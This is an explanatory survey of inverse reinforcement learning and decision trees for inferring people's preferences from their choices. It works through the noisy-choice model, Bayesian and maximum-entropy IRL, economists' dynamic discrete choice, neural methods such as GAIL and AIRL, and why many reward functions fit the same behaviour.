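# Inverse reinforcement learning and decision trees for inferring human preferences, including ethical ones

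## Choices, rewards and decision trees: the basic ideas

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from their actions. Given a record of those actions, a program looks for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, under which the actions would have been sensible. A decision tree is a set of branching if-then tests that leads from the facts of a case to an answer. Researchers who study preferences use trees either to reproduce people's choices directly or to write out a reward function in a form that a reader can check line by line. The same basic mathematics applies to small preferences, such as a taste for coffee in the morning, and to ethical ones, such as the weight someone gives to fairness when a fair outcome requires giving something up.

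### Reinforcement learning and its reverse

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. An agent, which may be a program, a robot or a model of a person, is in some situation (the technical literature calls it a state). It takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new situation, often partly by chance. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected discounted total of rewards,

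$$E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the total. Chess suits this set-up because its reward function is obvious, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. A program can play against itself and improve.

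Most human activity has no explicit score. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (1998) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. Two years later, Russell and Andrew Ng formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and presented three algorithms for solving it. The definition used today is much the same. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories (sequences of situations and the actions taken in them), given a full description of the agent's world except for its reward function.

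"Reverse reinforcement learning" is an informal name for inverse reinforcement learning. However, Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for a different method. Their method does not infer preferences but answers questions about the influence of the past, such as how much fuel a car should have left given that it has reached its destination.

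*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, in which engineers observe optimal behaviour and recover the objective behind it. Economists independently developed a very similar method, dynamic discrete choice, which also infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have ended up with closely related formulas.

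### Why infer preferences at all

The obvious alternative is to write the reward function by hand. Arora and Doshi try this for two cars at a motorway entrance, one merging and one already in the lane. They give the car in the lane +1 for actions that reduce the difference in speed near the merging point, and −1 for actions that increase it. This covers only speed matching. The merging car must also keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and each such requirement needs more tuning against the rest. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, adds that the designer would also have to weight the requirements, deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

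Lists of this kind tend to be incomplete. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh says she has often been stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind, because their programmers had told them to stop for moving objects.

Asking people avoids some of this, but most drivers, like the programmers, could not state the weight of a pedestrian relative to a stop sign. Animals cannot answer at all, and modelling their behaviour was among the uses Russell had in mind from the start. There are also far more records of behaviour than any survey could collect. Rawat and Rust cite a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

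Another alternative is to copy what people do without inferring their preferences. This works while the environment stays the same, but Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that even a slight change can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone is hardly any help in predicting the effect of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and computed how people with those preferences would act under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on how accurate the inferred preferences are.

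### Demonstrations and comparisons

The evidence comes in two main forms. One is a demonstration, which is a trajectory produced by the person whose preferences are being inferred. Russell gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A household robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should learn that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning.

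A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person preferred. Someone who looks at two routes on a phone and taps the one along the river has made one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of behaviour by showing people pairs of short video clips, each showing a segment of a trajectory. Viewers could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data.

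Learning from comparisons involves both asking people and inferring from their answers, so the two are less distinct than they first seem. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, people often find it easier to compare two things than to score each one, and their comparisons are often more reliable. Comparisons can also be used to teach behaviour that nobody can demonstrate. Alexander's example is a simulated runner with many joints. Almost anyone can tell whether it runs properly, but almost no one could work out the control signals that would make it do so. However, a single comparison carries little information. It shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so a program has to infer the strength from many answers.

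In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the set has two members. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have followed, so the coffee drinker has in effect chosen one morning from all the mornings open to her.

### The noisy-choice model

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. Ng and Russell assumed in 2000 that the observed behaviour was optimal, which is too strict for human beings. Suppose a woman makes coffee on 29 mornings and tea on the thirtieth, with nothing else different. If she always chooses the best option, the only reward functions that fit are those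 that rate coffee and tea exactly equal, which is surely wrong.

The usual repair is the noisy-choice model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. In its standard form (Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula it borrows) the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta v(b)}}$$

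Here $v(a)$ is the value of option $a$, and the sum runs over all the options available to the person. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses options with higher values. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

With two options, and $\beta$ set to 1, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

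$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{v(A)}}{e^{v(A)} + e^{v(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v(A) - v(B))}}$$

The chance of preferring A depends only on the difference between the two values. If the difference is 0, the chance is 50%. If it is 1, the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For the coffee drinker, odds of 29 to 1 correspond to a difference of about 3.4, so one cup of tea no longer cancels the evidence from the other mornings. Christiano and colleagues compare the model with chess ratings, where the difference in two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

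The same formula covers whole trajectories, with each trajectory's total reward in place of $v$, as *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) sets out. Fitting a reward function then means adjusting it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each choice the person made, the program adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that its current reward function gave to that choice. If the person chose A and the program had put A at 73%, the penalty is 0.31. If it had put A at 27%, the penalty is 1.31, which pushes the program harder to raise the value of A relative to B. Researchers still commonly connect preferences to rewards in this way, as *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) notes.

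The noise can be interpreted in different ways, which imply different things about the person. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' interpretation, in which people choose exactly what is best for them, given circumstances that the observer cannot see. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme-value distribution), the exponential formula follows. On another interpretation, the person simply makes mistakes. The cup of tea on the thirtieth morning may have been a slip, or it may have been a good decision because the milk had gone off, and the choice probabilities can look the same either way. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the Bradley-Terry model to make the calculation manageable, without claiming that human values really are single numbers.

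*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports, from both experiments and theory, that setting $\beta$ too high is especially harmful. A program that overestimates how reliable people are will treat their mistakes as preferences. In one case, a robot wrongly assumed that a person's demonstrations were rational and inferred the reward function poorly. When the robot instead estimated $\beta$ from data, it could predict that the demonstrations would be weak and ask for comparisons.

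### How to read and grow a decision tree

A decision tree starts with one test on a feature, a measured property of the situation or option, such as a temperature or a price. Each answer leads along a branch to another test or to an end point, called a leaf, which holds the output for any case that reaches it.

Growing a tree from data is a matter of repeated search. Suppose that a commuter's last ten journeys to work consist of six by bicycle (A) and four by bus (B), with a note of the temperature and of how many minutes she had to spare. The algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group of cases is. A common one is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared proportions. For the ten journeys it is

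$$1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$$

A group with only one outcome has an impurity of 0, and an even mixture of two outcomes has 0.5.

The algorithm now tries every feature and every useful threshold. One candidate is "warmer than 18 °C?" She cycled on all three journeys that pass this test, so that group has an impurity of 0. The other seven journeys were three by bicycle and four by bus, which gives an impurity of about 0.49. Weighting each group by its size gives $0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.49 = 0.34$. The cooler group is slightly more mixed than the original ten journeys, but the weighted average is lower. Another candidate is "at least 15 minutes to spare?" On the five days when she had the time, she cycled four times and took the bus once. On the other five, she cycled twice and took the bus three times. The weighted impurity is 0.40, so the algorithm keeps the temperature test, which has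 the lower value.

It then repeats the search inside each group that is still mixed. Among the seven cooler days, the question about spare time now works well: she took the bus on all three rushed days and cycled on three of the other four. The tree so far reads:

- If it is warmer than 18 °C, she cycles.
- If it is 18 °C or cooler and she has at least 15 minutes to spare, she cycles.
- If it is 18 °C or cooler and she has less time than that, she takes the bus.

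These rules get nine of the ten journeys right. The exception is one bus ride on a cool day with time to spare. Another split could isolate it, perhaps because it was the only Tuesday in the group. The tree would then fit all ten days but would probably predict the eleventh less well. Practitioners guard against this by stopping the splitting early, for instance when a group has too few cases or the tree reaches a set depth. They also prune, which means growing a large tree and then removing branches that don't improve predictions on held-out cases, or that improve the fit by less than a fixed penalty for each extra leaf.

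The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step and never checks whether a weaker first split would have led to a better tree overall. When the leaves hold numbers instead of categories, the procedure is the same, but mixture is usually measured by the variance within each group.

### What a tree can stand for

The commuter's tree is a policy tree, which maps each situation to an action and so would describe what a person tends to do in that situation. Its leaves can also hold proportions. The leaf for cool days with time to spare would then give a 75% chance of cycling, which allows for the noise in her choices.

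A comparison tree takes two options and returns the one the person prefers. For two routes, it might first check whether one is more than ten minutes faster and, if neither is, which one has less traffic. Such a tree would show which differences between options determine a person's choice, and in what order they apply.

A reward tree assigns a reward to a situation or action, as in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021). It might assign 3 to a dry ride, 1 to a bus journey and 0 to a wet ride. These numbers would represent how much a person values each kind of outcome relative to the others.

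The same test can appear in all of these trees and mean something different in each. If a policy tree predicts that the commuter takes the bus when it rains, she may dislike getting wet, or the cycle path may flood. A low number for wet rides in a reward tree is a stronger claim, that she minds the rain itself. That claim takes more evidence to support, but it can also help predict her choices when new options appear. If the city opens a tram line, the policy tree has no leaf for trams, but a reward tree with tests on travel time and exposure to the weather gives the tram a value once somebody measures both.

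## Working back from observed actions to a reward function

The earliest IRL algorithms assumed that the observed person or animal always acts optimally. Each action then rules out every reward function under which some other action would have been better. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell expressed this as a condition that a computer can check. Most later methods developed from attempts to fix the condition's weaknesses.

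### The optimality condition

Suppose a cat in a house with a sunroom, a kitchen and a hall can go to any room in one move or stay where it is, and it always chooses the sunroom. The problem is to work out what rewards the three rooms could have for the cat.

Call the chosen action $a_1$ and any alternative $a$, and let $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each situation. As The Gradient sets out, Ng and Russell proved that always taking $a_1$ is optimal if and only if, for every alternative $a$,

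$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $P_{a_1}$ is a table of probabilities that shows where $a_1$ leads, with a row for each current situation and a column for each possible next one. $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The expression $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is shorthand for an endless sum:

$$R + \gamma P_{a_1} R + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 R + \dots$$

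This is the current reward plus the discounted reward the agent can expect at each later step, which gives the value of starting in each situation and always taking $a_1$. $P_a$ contains the transition probabilities for the alternative action $a$. Multiplying the values by $P_{a_1} - P_a$ gives, for each situation, the expected value after taking $a_1$ minus the expected value after taking $a$. The sign $\succeq 0$ means that none of these differences may be negative.

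The reward of the current situation cancels out of the comparison because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this step when deriving the condition.

For the cat, the condition is that the sunroom's reward must be at least as high as the kitchen's and the hall's. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100, 99 and 99. Three zeros also satisfy it, because a cat with no preference among the rooms loses nothing by sitting in the sunroom. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward function.

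Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the candidates. It favours a large gap between the best action and the next best, and it penalises large rewards. With $V$ for the list of values above, the program maximises

$$\sum_s \min_{a \neq a_1} \left[(P_{a_1} - P_a)V\right]_s - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

and keeps every reward between fixed limits, say −1 and 1, because otherwise it could widen the gap forever by multiplying all the rewards. The first sum is the margin term. The second is the sparsity term, which pushes rewards to exactly zero unless they do enough to explain the behaviour. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength.

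If $\lambda$ is below 1.5, the cat's sunroom gets a reward of 1 and the other rooms get −1 each. Between 1.5 and 3, the sunroom still gets 1 but the other rooms get 0, which is probably how most people would describe the cat's preferences. Above 3, all the rewards are 0. The cat behaves the same way in all three cases, so the differences come only from the analyst's choice of $\lambda$.

An observer seldom knows the whole policy, so Ng and Russell also give an algorithm that works from recorded trajectories. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. The algorithm finds weights that give the demonstrations a higher total reward than any policy it has generated so far, then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the comparison set, and repeats.

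Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, identify two weaknesses in the basic method. The method needs a good estimate of what the demonstrator would do in every situation, which is hard to get if the demonstrator rarely encounters some of them. In some environments, the method also has no gap to maximise, because every action has an equally good alternative.

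### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to copy an expert's performance without settling which reward function is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The value of a policy then depends on behaviour only through the discounted total of each feature:

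$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

If a learner's feature totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its value is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. This holds for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, including the expert's own, whatever they are.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature totals from the demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
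2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The result is a list of policies. A person can pick an acceptable one by hand, or the program can mix them, choosing one at random at the start of each run so that the average totals match the expert's. A mixture can match these averages without resembling the expert. If the only feature were distance from the kerb, driving in the left lane on half the trips and in the right lane on the other half would match a driver who always stays in the middle.

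In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, on a road where the car always moved faster than the traffic. Two of the styles involved hitting other cars on purpose. The program used 15 features to describe the lane and the distance to the nearest car. It ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then selected a policy by inspection.

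| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

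The learned policies copied all five styles, and the weights mostly make sense. But the weights don't reliably show what the driver preferred, and Abbeel and Ng don't guarantee that they do. In the last style, the driver never left the middle lane, so the two minutes of driving contain no evidence about whether he preferred the left lane or the right. Yet the program gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51.

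The researchers also tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where each move failed 30% of the time. It needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, and methods that copied actions directly needed far more. The theoretical guarantee is much more cautious. With $k$ features, the number of demonstrations that suffices to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability $1 - \delta$ is

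$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For 15 features, 95% confidence and a loss of at most 5% of the largest possible total, this comes to about 77,000 demonstrations, whereas the simulator experiments used one demonstration for each style.

### Bayesian IRL

Margin methods look for a reward function under which the demonstration earns clearly more reward than every alternative. Rawat and Rust report that Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features always leave out something the expert cared about.

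Take an invented example. A woman walking home can cross a neighbour's flower bed, which takes 2 steps and means treading on the bed once, or go round it, which takes 4. Let each step cost her 1, and let $b$ be the cost of treading on the bed. Crossing then has a total reward of $-2 - b$ and going round has a total of −4. Under the noisy-choice model, with $\beta$ set to 1, the chance that she goes round is

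$$P(\text{round}) = \sigma(b - 2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Over ten days she goes round nine times and crosses once. The noisy-choice model makes her record most probable when $\sigma(b - 2) = 0.9$, which gives $b = 2 + \ln 9$, or about 4.2. Keeping off the flowers is worth a little over four steps to her.

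Ten walks are not much evidence for a figure that precise. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published in 2007, gives a probability for each possible reward function. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each reward function before seeing the data. The program multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward function, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table shows the calculation for four candidate values of $b$, all equally likely at the start.

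| Value of $b$ | Before any walks | After going round 9 times in 10 | After going round 10 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 67% | 13% |
| 6 | 25% | 27% | 40% |
| 8 | 25% | 4% | 47% |

The nine-in-ten record makes a value near 2 very unlikely, but leaves a fair chance that the true value is nearer 6 than 4. The last column, where she never crosses, shows a limit of the method. Every increase in $b$ makes that record more probable, so no single value fits best, and the method favors the highest candidate whether the list ends at 6 or 20. Never stepping on the bed is therefore good evidence that $b$ is large, but it reveals almost nothing about how large.

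Realistic problems have too many reward functions to list, so the program samples them. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw a candidate reward function and noise level from the prior and compute the choices they would produce. If the recorded actions are at least as probable under the new candidate as under the current one, the program moves to the new one. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the actions' probability under the new candidate divided by their probability under the current one. After thousands of rounds, the share of rounds spent on each candidate reflects its probability given the data.

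Their paper treats IRL as a form of preference elicitation, the long-standing problem in decision theory of finding out which outcomes a person prefers and by how much. Preference elicitation usually involves asking about fixed options, whereas in IRL the person acts in a changing environment and the observer generally can't choose what to ask. The Bayesian formulation also allows for preferences that aren't sums of rewards. In their example, someone collects gold coins in a maze with traps, and her satisfaction is the logarithm of the number of coins if she gets out and zero if she doesn't.

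In their experiments, simulated agents acted with varying amounts of noise in randomly generated environments and mazes, with 100 runs per setting. The simpler of their two sampling methods consistently inferred rewards that led to better policies than the agents' own, judged by the agents' true reward functions. Ng and Russell's method, Ramachandran and Amir's method and a game-theoretic method did not on average improve on the agents' policies.

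A learner can do better than its teacher because the noise is separate from the preference. A policy built on $b = 4.2$ always goes round the flower bed. That serves the woman better than her own habits do if her one crossing was a lapse, but worse that day if she crossed because a dog was loose on the path. The simulated agents' deviations were random and followed the formula that the method assumes, so the results show that the inference works when its assumption about noise is correct. It is harder to know whether that assumption is correct for people.

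According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the most probable reward function under a particular prior, which concentrates rewards near zero. Choosing a sparsity term therefore amounts to assuming that most situations don't matter to the agent.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ramachandran and Amir applied the noisy-choice formula to one action at a time, using values that assumed perfect choices from then on. As a result, equally good routes can get different probabilities just because of where they fork. Suppose a walker can take a road home, or a lane that later forks into two paths, and all three routes are equally good. At the first junction the road and the lane have the same value, so each gets 50%. The fork then splits the lane's share, so each path gets only 25%.

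Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assigned probabilities to whole trajectories:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau')}}$$

$f(\tau)$ is the list of feature totals along trajectory $\tau$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights to be learned. The denominator sums over every possible trajectory. Routes with equal rewards now get equal probabilities, a third each in the example.

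This exponential formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which gives the method its name. Many different patterns of behaviour can have the same feature totals, as the mixtures of driving policies showed, and the principle selects the distribution that is as even as possible while still matching the known totals. Suppose the flower bed has two ways round it, both 4 steps long, and an analyst knows only that the walker treads on the bed once in ten walks. The other nine walks could be split between the two ways in any proportion. Under the principle, each way round gets 45% of all walks.

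The same weights also make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The slope of the log-probability, which shows how to improve each weight, is a simple difference:

$$\nabla_\theta = f_{\text{observed}} - f_{\text{expected}}$$

If the model treads on the bed more often than the person does, treading needs a lower weight. Training on the original example, with one way round, goes like this:

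1. Start with a guess at the weights. Keep the cost of a step at 1 and begin with $b = 0$, so that treading on the bed costs nothing.
2. Work backwards from the end of the walk to find the value of each situation, allowing for noisy choices later on. These values give the probability of each action.
3. Work forwards from the start, using those probabilities, to find the expected feature totals. With $b = 0$ the model crosses on 88% of walks, which makes 0.88 treads per walk.
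4. Subtract these from the totals in the record. The woman treads on the bed 0.1 times per walk, so the difference is −0.78.
5. Change each weight by a fixed multiple of its difference. With a multiple of 1, $b$ rises to 0.78.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the differences are close to zero. Here $b$ goes to 1.45, then 1.99, and eventually settles at 4.2, where the model also crosses once in ten walks.

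The estimate of $b$ depends on what counts as a separate trajectory. If there are two ways round the bed, the model counts both, so a smaller dislike of treading on flowers explains the same record, and $b$ falls to $2 + \ln 4.5$, or about 3.5. That is reasonable if the two routes really are different, but if they are opposite pavements of the same street, the analyst has lowered the estimate by 0.7 steps just by drawing a more detailed map.

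Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for navigation and driving, where they describe the data as inherently noisy and imperfect. They applied it to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and Rawat and Rust report that it was nearly 80% accurate on routes kept out of the training data. A model of route preferences can also help predict where a driver is going. If the first half of a trip makes sense as a route to the stadium but not to the airport, the stadium becomes more probable.

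The 2008 version works correctly only when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, its measure of randomness includes the environment as well as the person's choices, and the resulting model takes too many risks. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues corrected this with maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

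### The same model in economics

Economists had been using nearly the same model since the 1980s. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's theory of single choices to sequences of choices. In his model, each action's reward has a part that the researcher can see and a part that only the person knows, such as the dog on the path. If the hidden parts follow the extreme-value distribution and are independent from one moment to the next, the value of a situation is

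$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right]$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. Maximum causal entropy IRL computes the same quantity in step 2 of its training loop. For the walker at the fork, the formula adds $\ln 2$ to the value of the lane, because it has two good continuations, and this is what brings the three routes to a third each.

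The choice probabilities match too, but the two fields explain them differently. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to the hidden part of the reward. In the maximum entropy version, the woman acts as if she gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust say it isn't clear why anyone would care about that. They mention a third account, Matejka and McKay's, in which the same formula describes someone who has to make an effort to learn about the options.

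Economists mainly wanted to predict the effects of new policies, so they worked mostly on statistical precision and on the conditions under which a forecast is valid. They also found ways to save computation. Rust's original procedure, like the training loop above, re-solves the whole planning problem for every new guess at the preferences. In general, the number of operations in each step of his solution method grows with the cube of the number of situations, so a street map with 10,000 junctions requires on the order of a trillion operations per step.

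In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid most of this. The data already show how often people choose each action in each situation. From those frequencies, the program can compute the feature totals that would follow each action, and it only has to do so once. Abbeel and Ng later matched the same kind of totals. Fitting the weights is then little harder than for a single choice. The estimates are less precise because the observed frequencies contain errors, but later economists found ways to recover much of the lost precision.

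IRL researchers mostly wanted machines that could drive or handle objects. They developed methods for problems with too many situations to list. Some of these methods use neural networks, and some learn from recorded transitions without a model of the environment.

Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which the economists' approach made correct predictions. Todd and Wolpin (2006), for instance, estimated preferences from a control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to past choices, because a model that only copied the control group's behaviour would have predicted no change.

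### Beliefs as well as preferences

To use any of these methods, an observer needs to know what the person expects to happen. Suppose the woman wrongly thinks that the way round takes 6 steps. Her choices then follow $\sigma(b - 4)$, so if she goes round nine times in ten, $b$ is about 6.2 instead of 4.2. An observer who assumes that she knows the true distance will underestimate how much she cares about the flowers.

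The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, which means people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that newer methods that need no model of the environment make the same assumption without stating it. These methods learn from what happened after each action and treat it as what the person expected.

Observers can recover beliefs when they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust's example is a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, which Rust co-wrote. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. They also placed some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, then used the direction of each serve to infer the server's beliefs about how direction affects the chance of winning. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why professionals don't serve optimally.

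Few situations have such an obvious goal. Rawat and Rust conclude that when neither beliefs nor preferences are known, researchers have to base their predictions on strong assumptions about both, which are hard to verify. Psychologists have built models in which an observer infers someone's desires and beliefs at the same time, including false beliefs. There is much less work on people who can't calculate the best action even when their beliefs are correct.

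### Neural networks

The methods described so far need someone to choose the features, and most also need a list of all possible situations. Neural networks can relax both requirements. In 2016, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published Guided Cost Learning, which uses a network as the reward function in maximum entropy IRL. Their program improves its policy only a little between updates to the reward, whereas earlier methods solved the planning problem completely each time. Its sample trajectories therefore come from an out-of-date policy, so it corrects the averages by giving more weight to trajectories that the policy produces too rarely.

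In the same year, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One network chooses actions, and another, the discriminator, estimates whether a given action in a given situation came from the human or the first network. The first network earns more reward when the discriminator rates its actions as more likely to be human, and training continues until the two sources are indistinguishable. This requires no model of the environment, but it doesn't produce a useful reward function. A perfectly trained discriminator gives every action a 50% chance of being human, so its estimates can't be used to infer why the human chose an action.

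Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, keeps the contest between networks but splits the discriminator's score into parts:

$$f(s, a, s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is meant to capture the reward itself, and $h$ the value of being in a situation because of what it leads to. Fu and colleagues tested this split on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling two of its legs after training. The policy from GAIL failed completely. When they trained a new policy on the reward from AIRL, the robot learned to crawl.

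The mathematical guarantee behind the split applies only when the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the situation. It covers a dislike of standing on flowers, but not the price of a ticket, which depends on the action of buying. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) got around this limit in a study of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can always stop, so the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero and measured all other rewards against it. Their networks took the text of the chapters as input. The inferred preferences suggested that giving keen readers free access can keep them reading through the weaker episodes and increase what they buy later.

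The flower-bed model has one unknown number, which is easy to interpret. The Google Maps route model has 360 million parameters, and nobody can tell from them how much travellers dislike hills. But it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%, and Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting.

One response is to train the large model first and then fit a small one to it. For travel behaviour, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with AIRL, then fitted a standard choice model, with one readable weight for each feature, to the network's probabilities. The weights describe the network, so they describe the travellers only as well as the network does. They also miss anything that a weighted sum of those features can't represent.

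Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) avoid the problem by keeping the reward as a readable weighted sum of known features. They use flexible approximation only for the long-run consequences of each action, where readability matters less. Other recent work lets the reward itself be a network and tries to make the estimates more reliable or reduce the computation they require. Kang and colleagues (2025) proved that their method, GLADIUS, converges on the right answer without a model of the environment if its networks can represent the true values and the reward of one action in each situation is known. Rawat and Rust write that Oğuz and Bray (2026) report speeding up the economists' version by as much as a thousand times, with neural networks allowed as reward functions. This makes complicated reward functions much faster to fit, but no easier to read.

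## Why the same actions fit many different preferences

Every method in the previous section produces a reward function, but many other reward functions usually explain the same actions just as well. Some of this ambiguity would remain even if people were perfectly rational and an observer could watch them forever, but watching them in varied surroundings can resolve much of it. The rest comes from human error, because an odd choice may be a mistake or a real preference. Resolving this part also requires assumptions about people that observation can't supply.

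### Rewards that a perfectly rational person could have

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every reward if the person can't end the process early. These changes do little harm, because the person's order of preference stays the same.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, can change what a person appears to care about. It starts with any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives a number to each situation. The new reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in $s'$ is

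$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The person receives the potential of a situation on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Along a trajectory, each payment cancels the one before, which leaves

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

if the trajectory goes on forever or ends where the potential is zero. All routes from the same starting point therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

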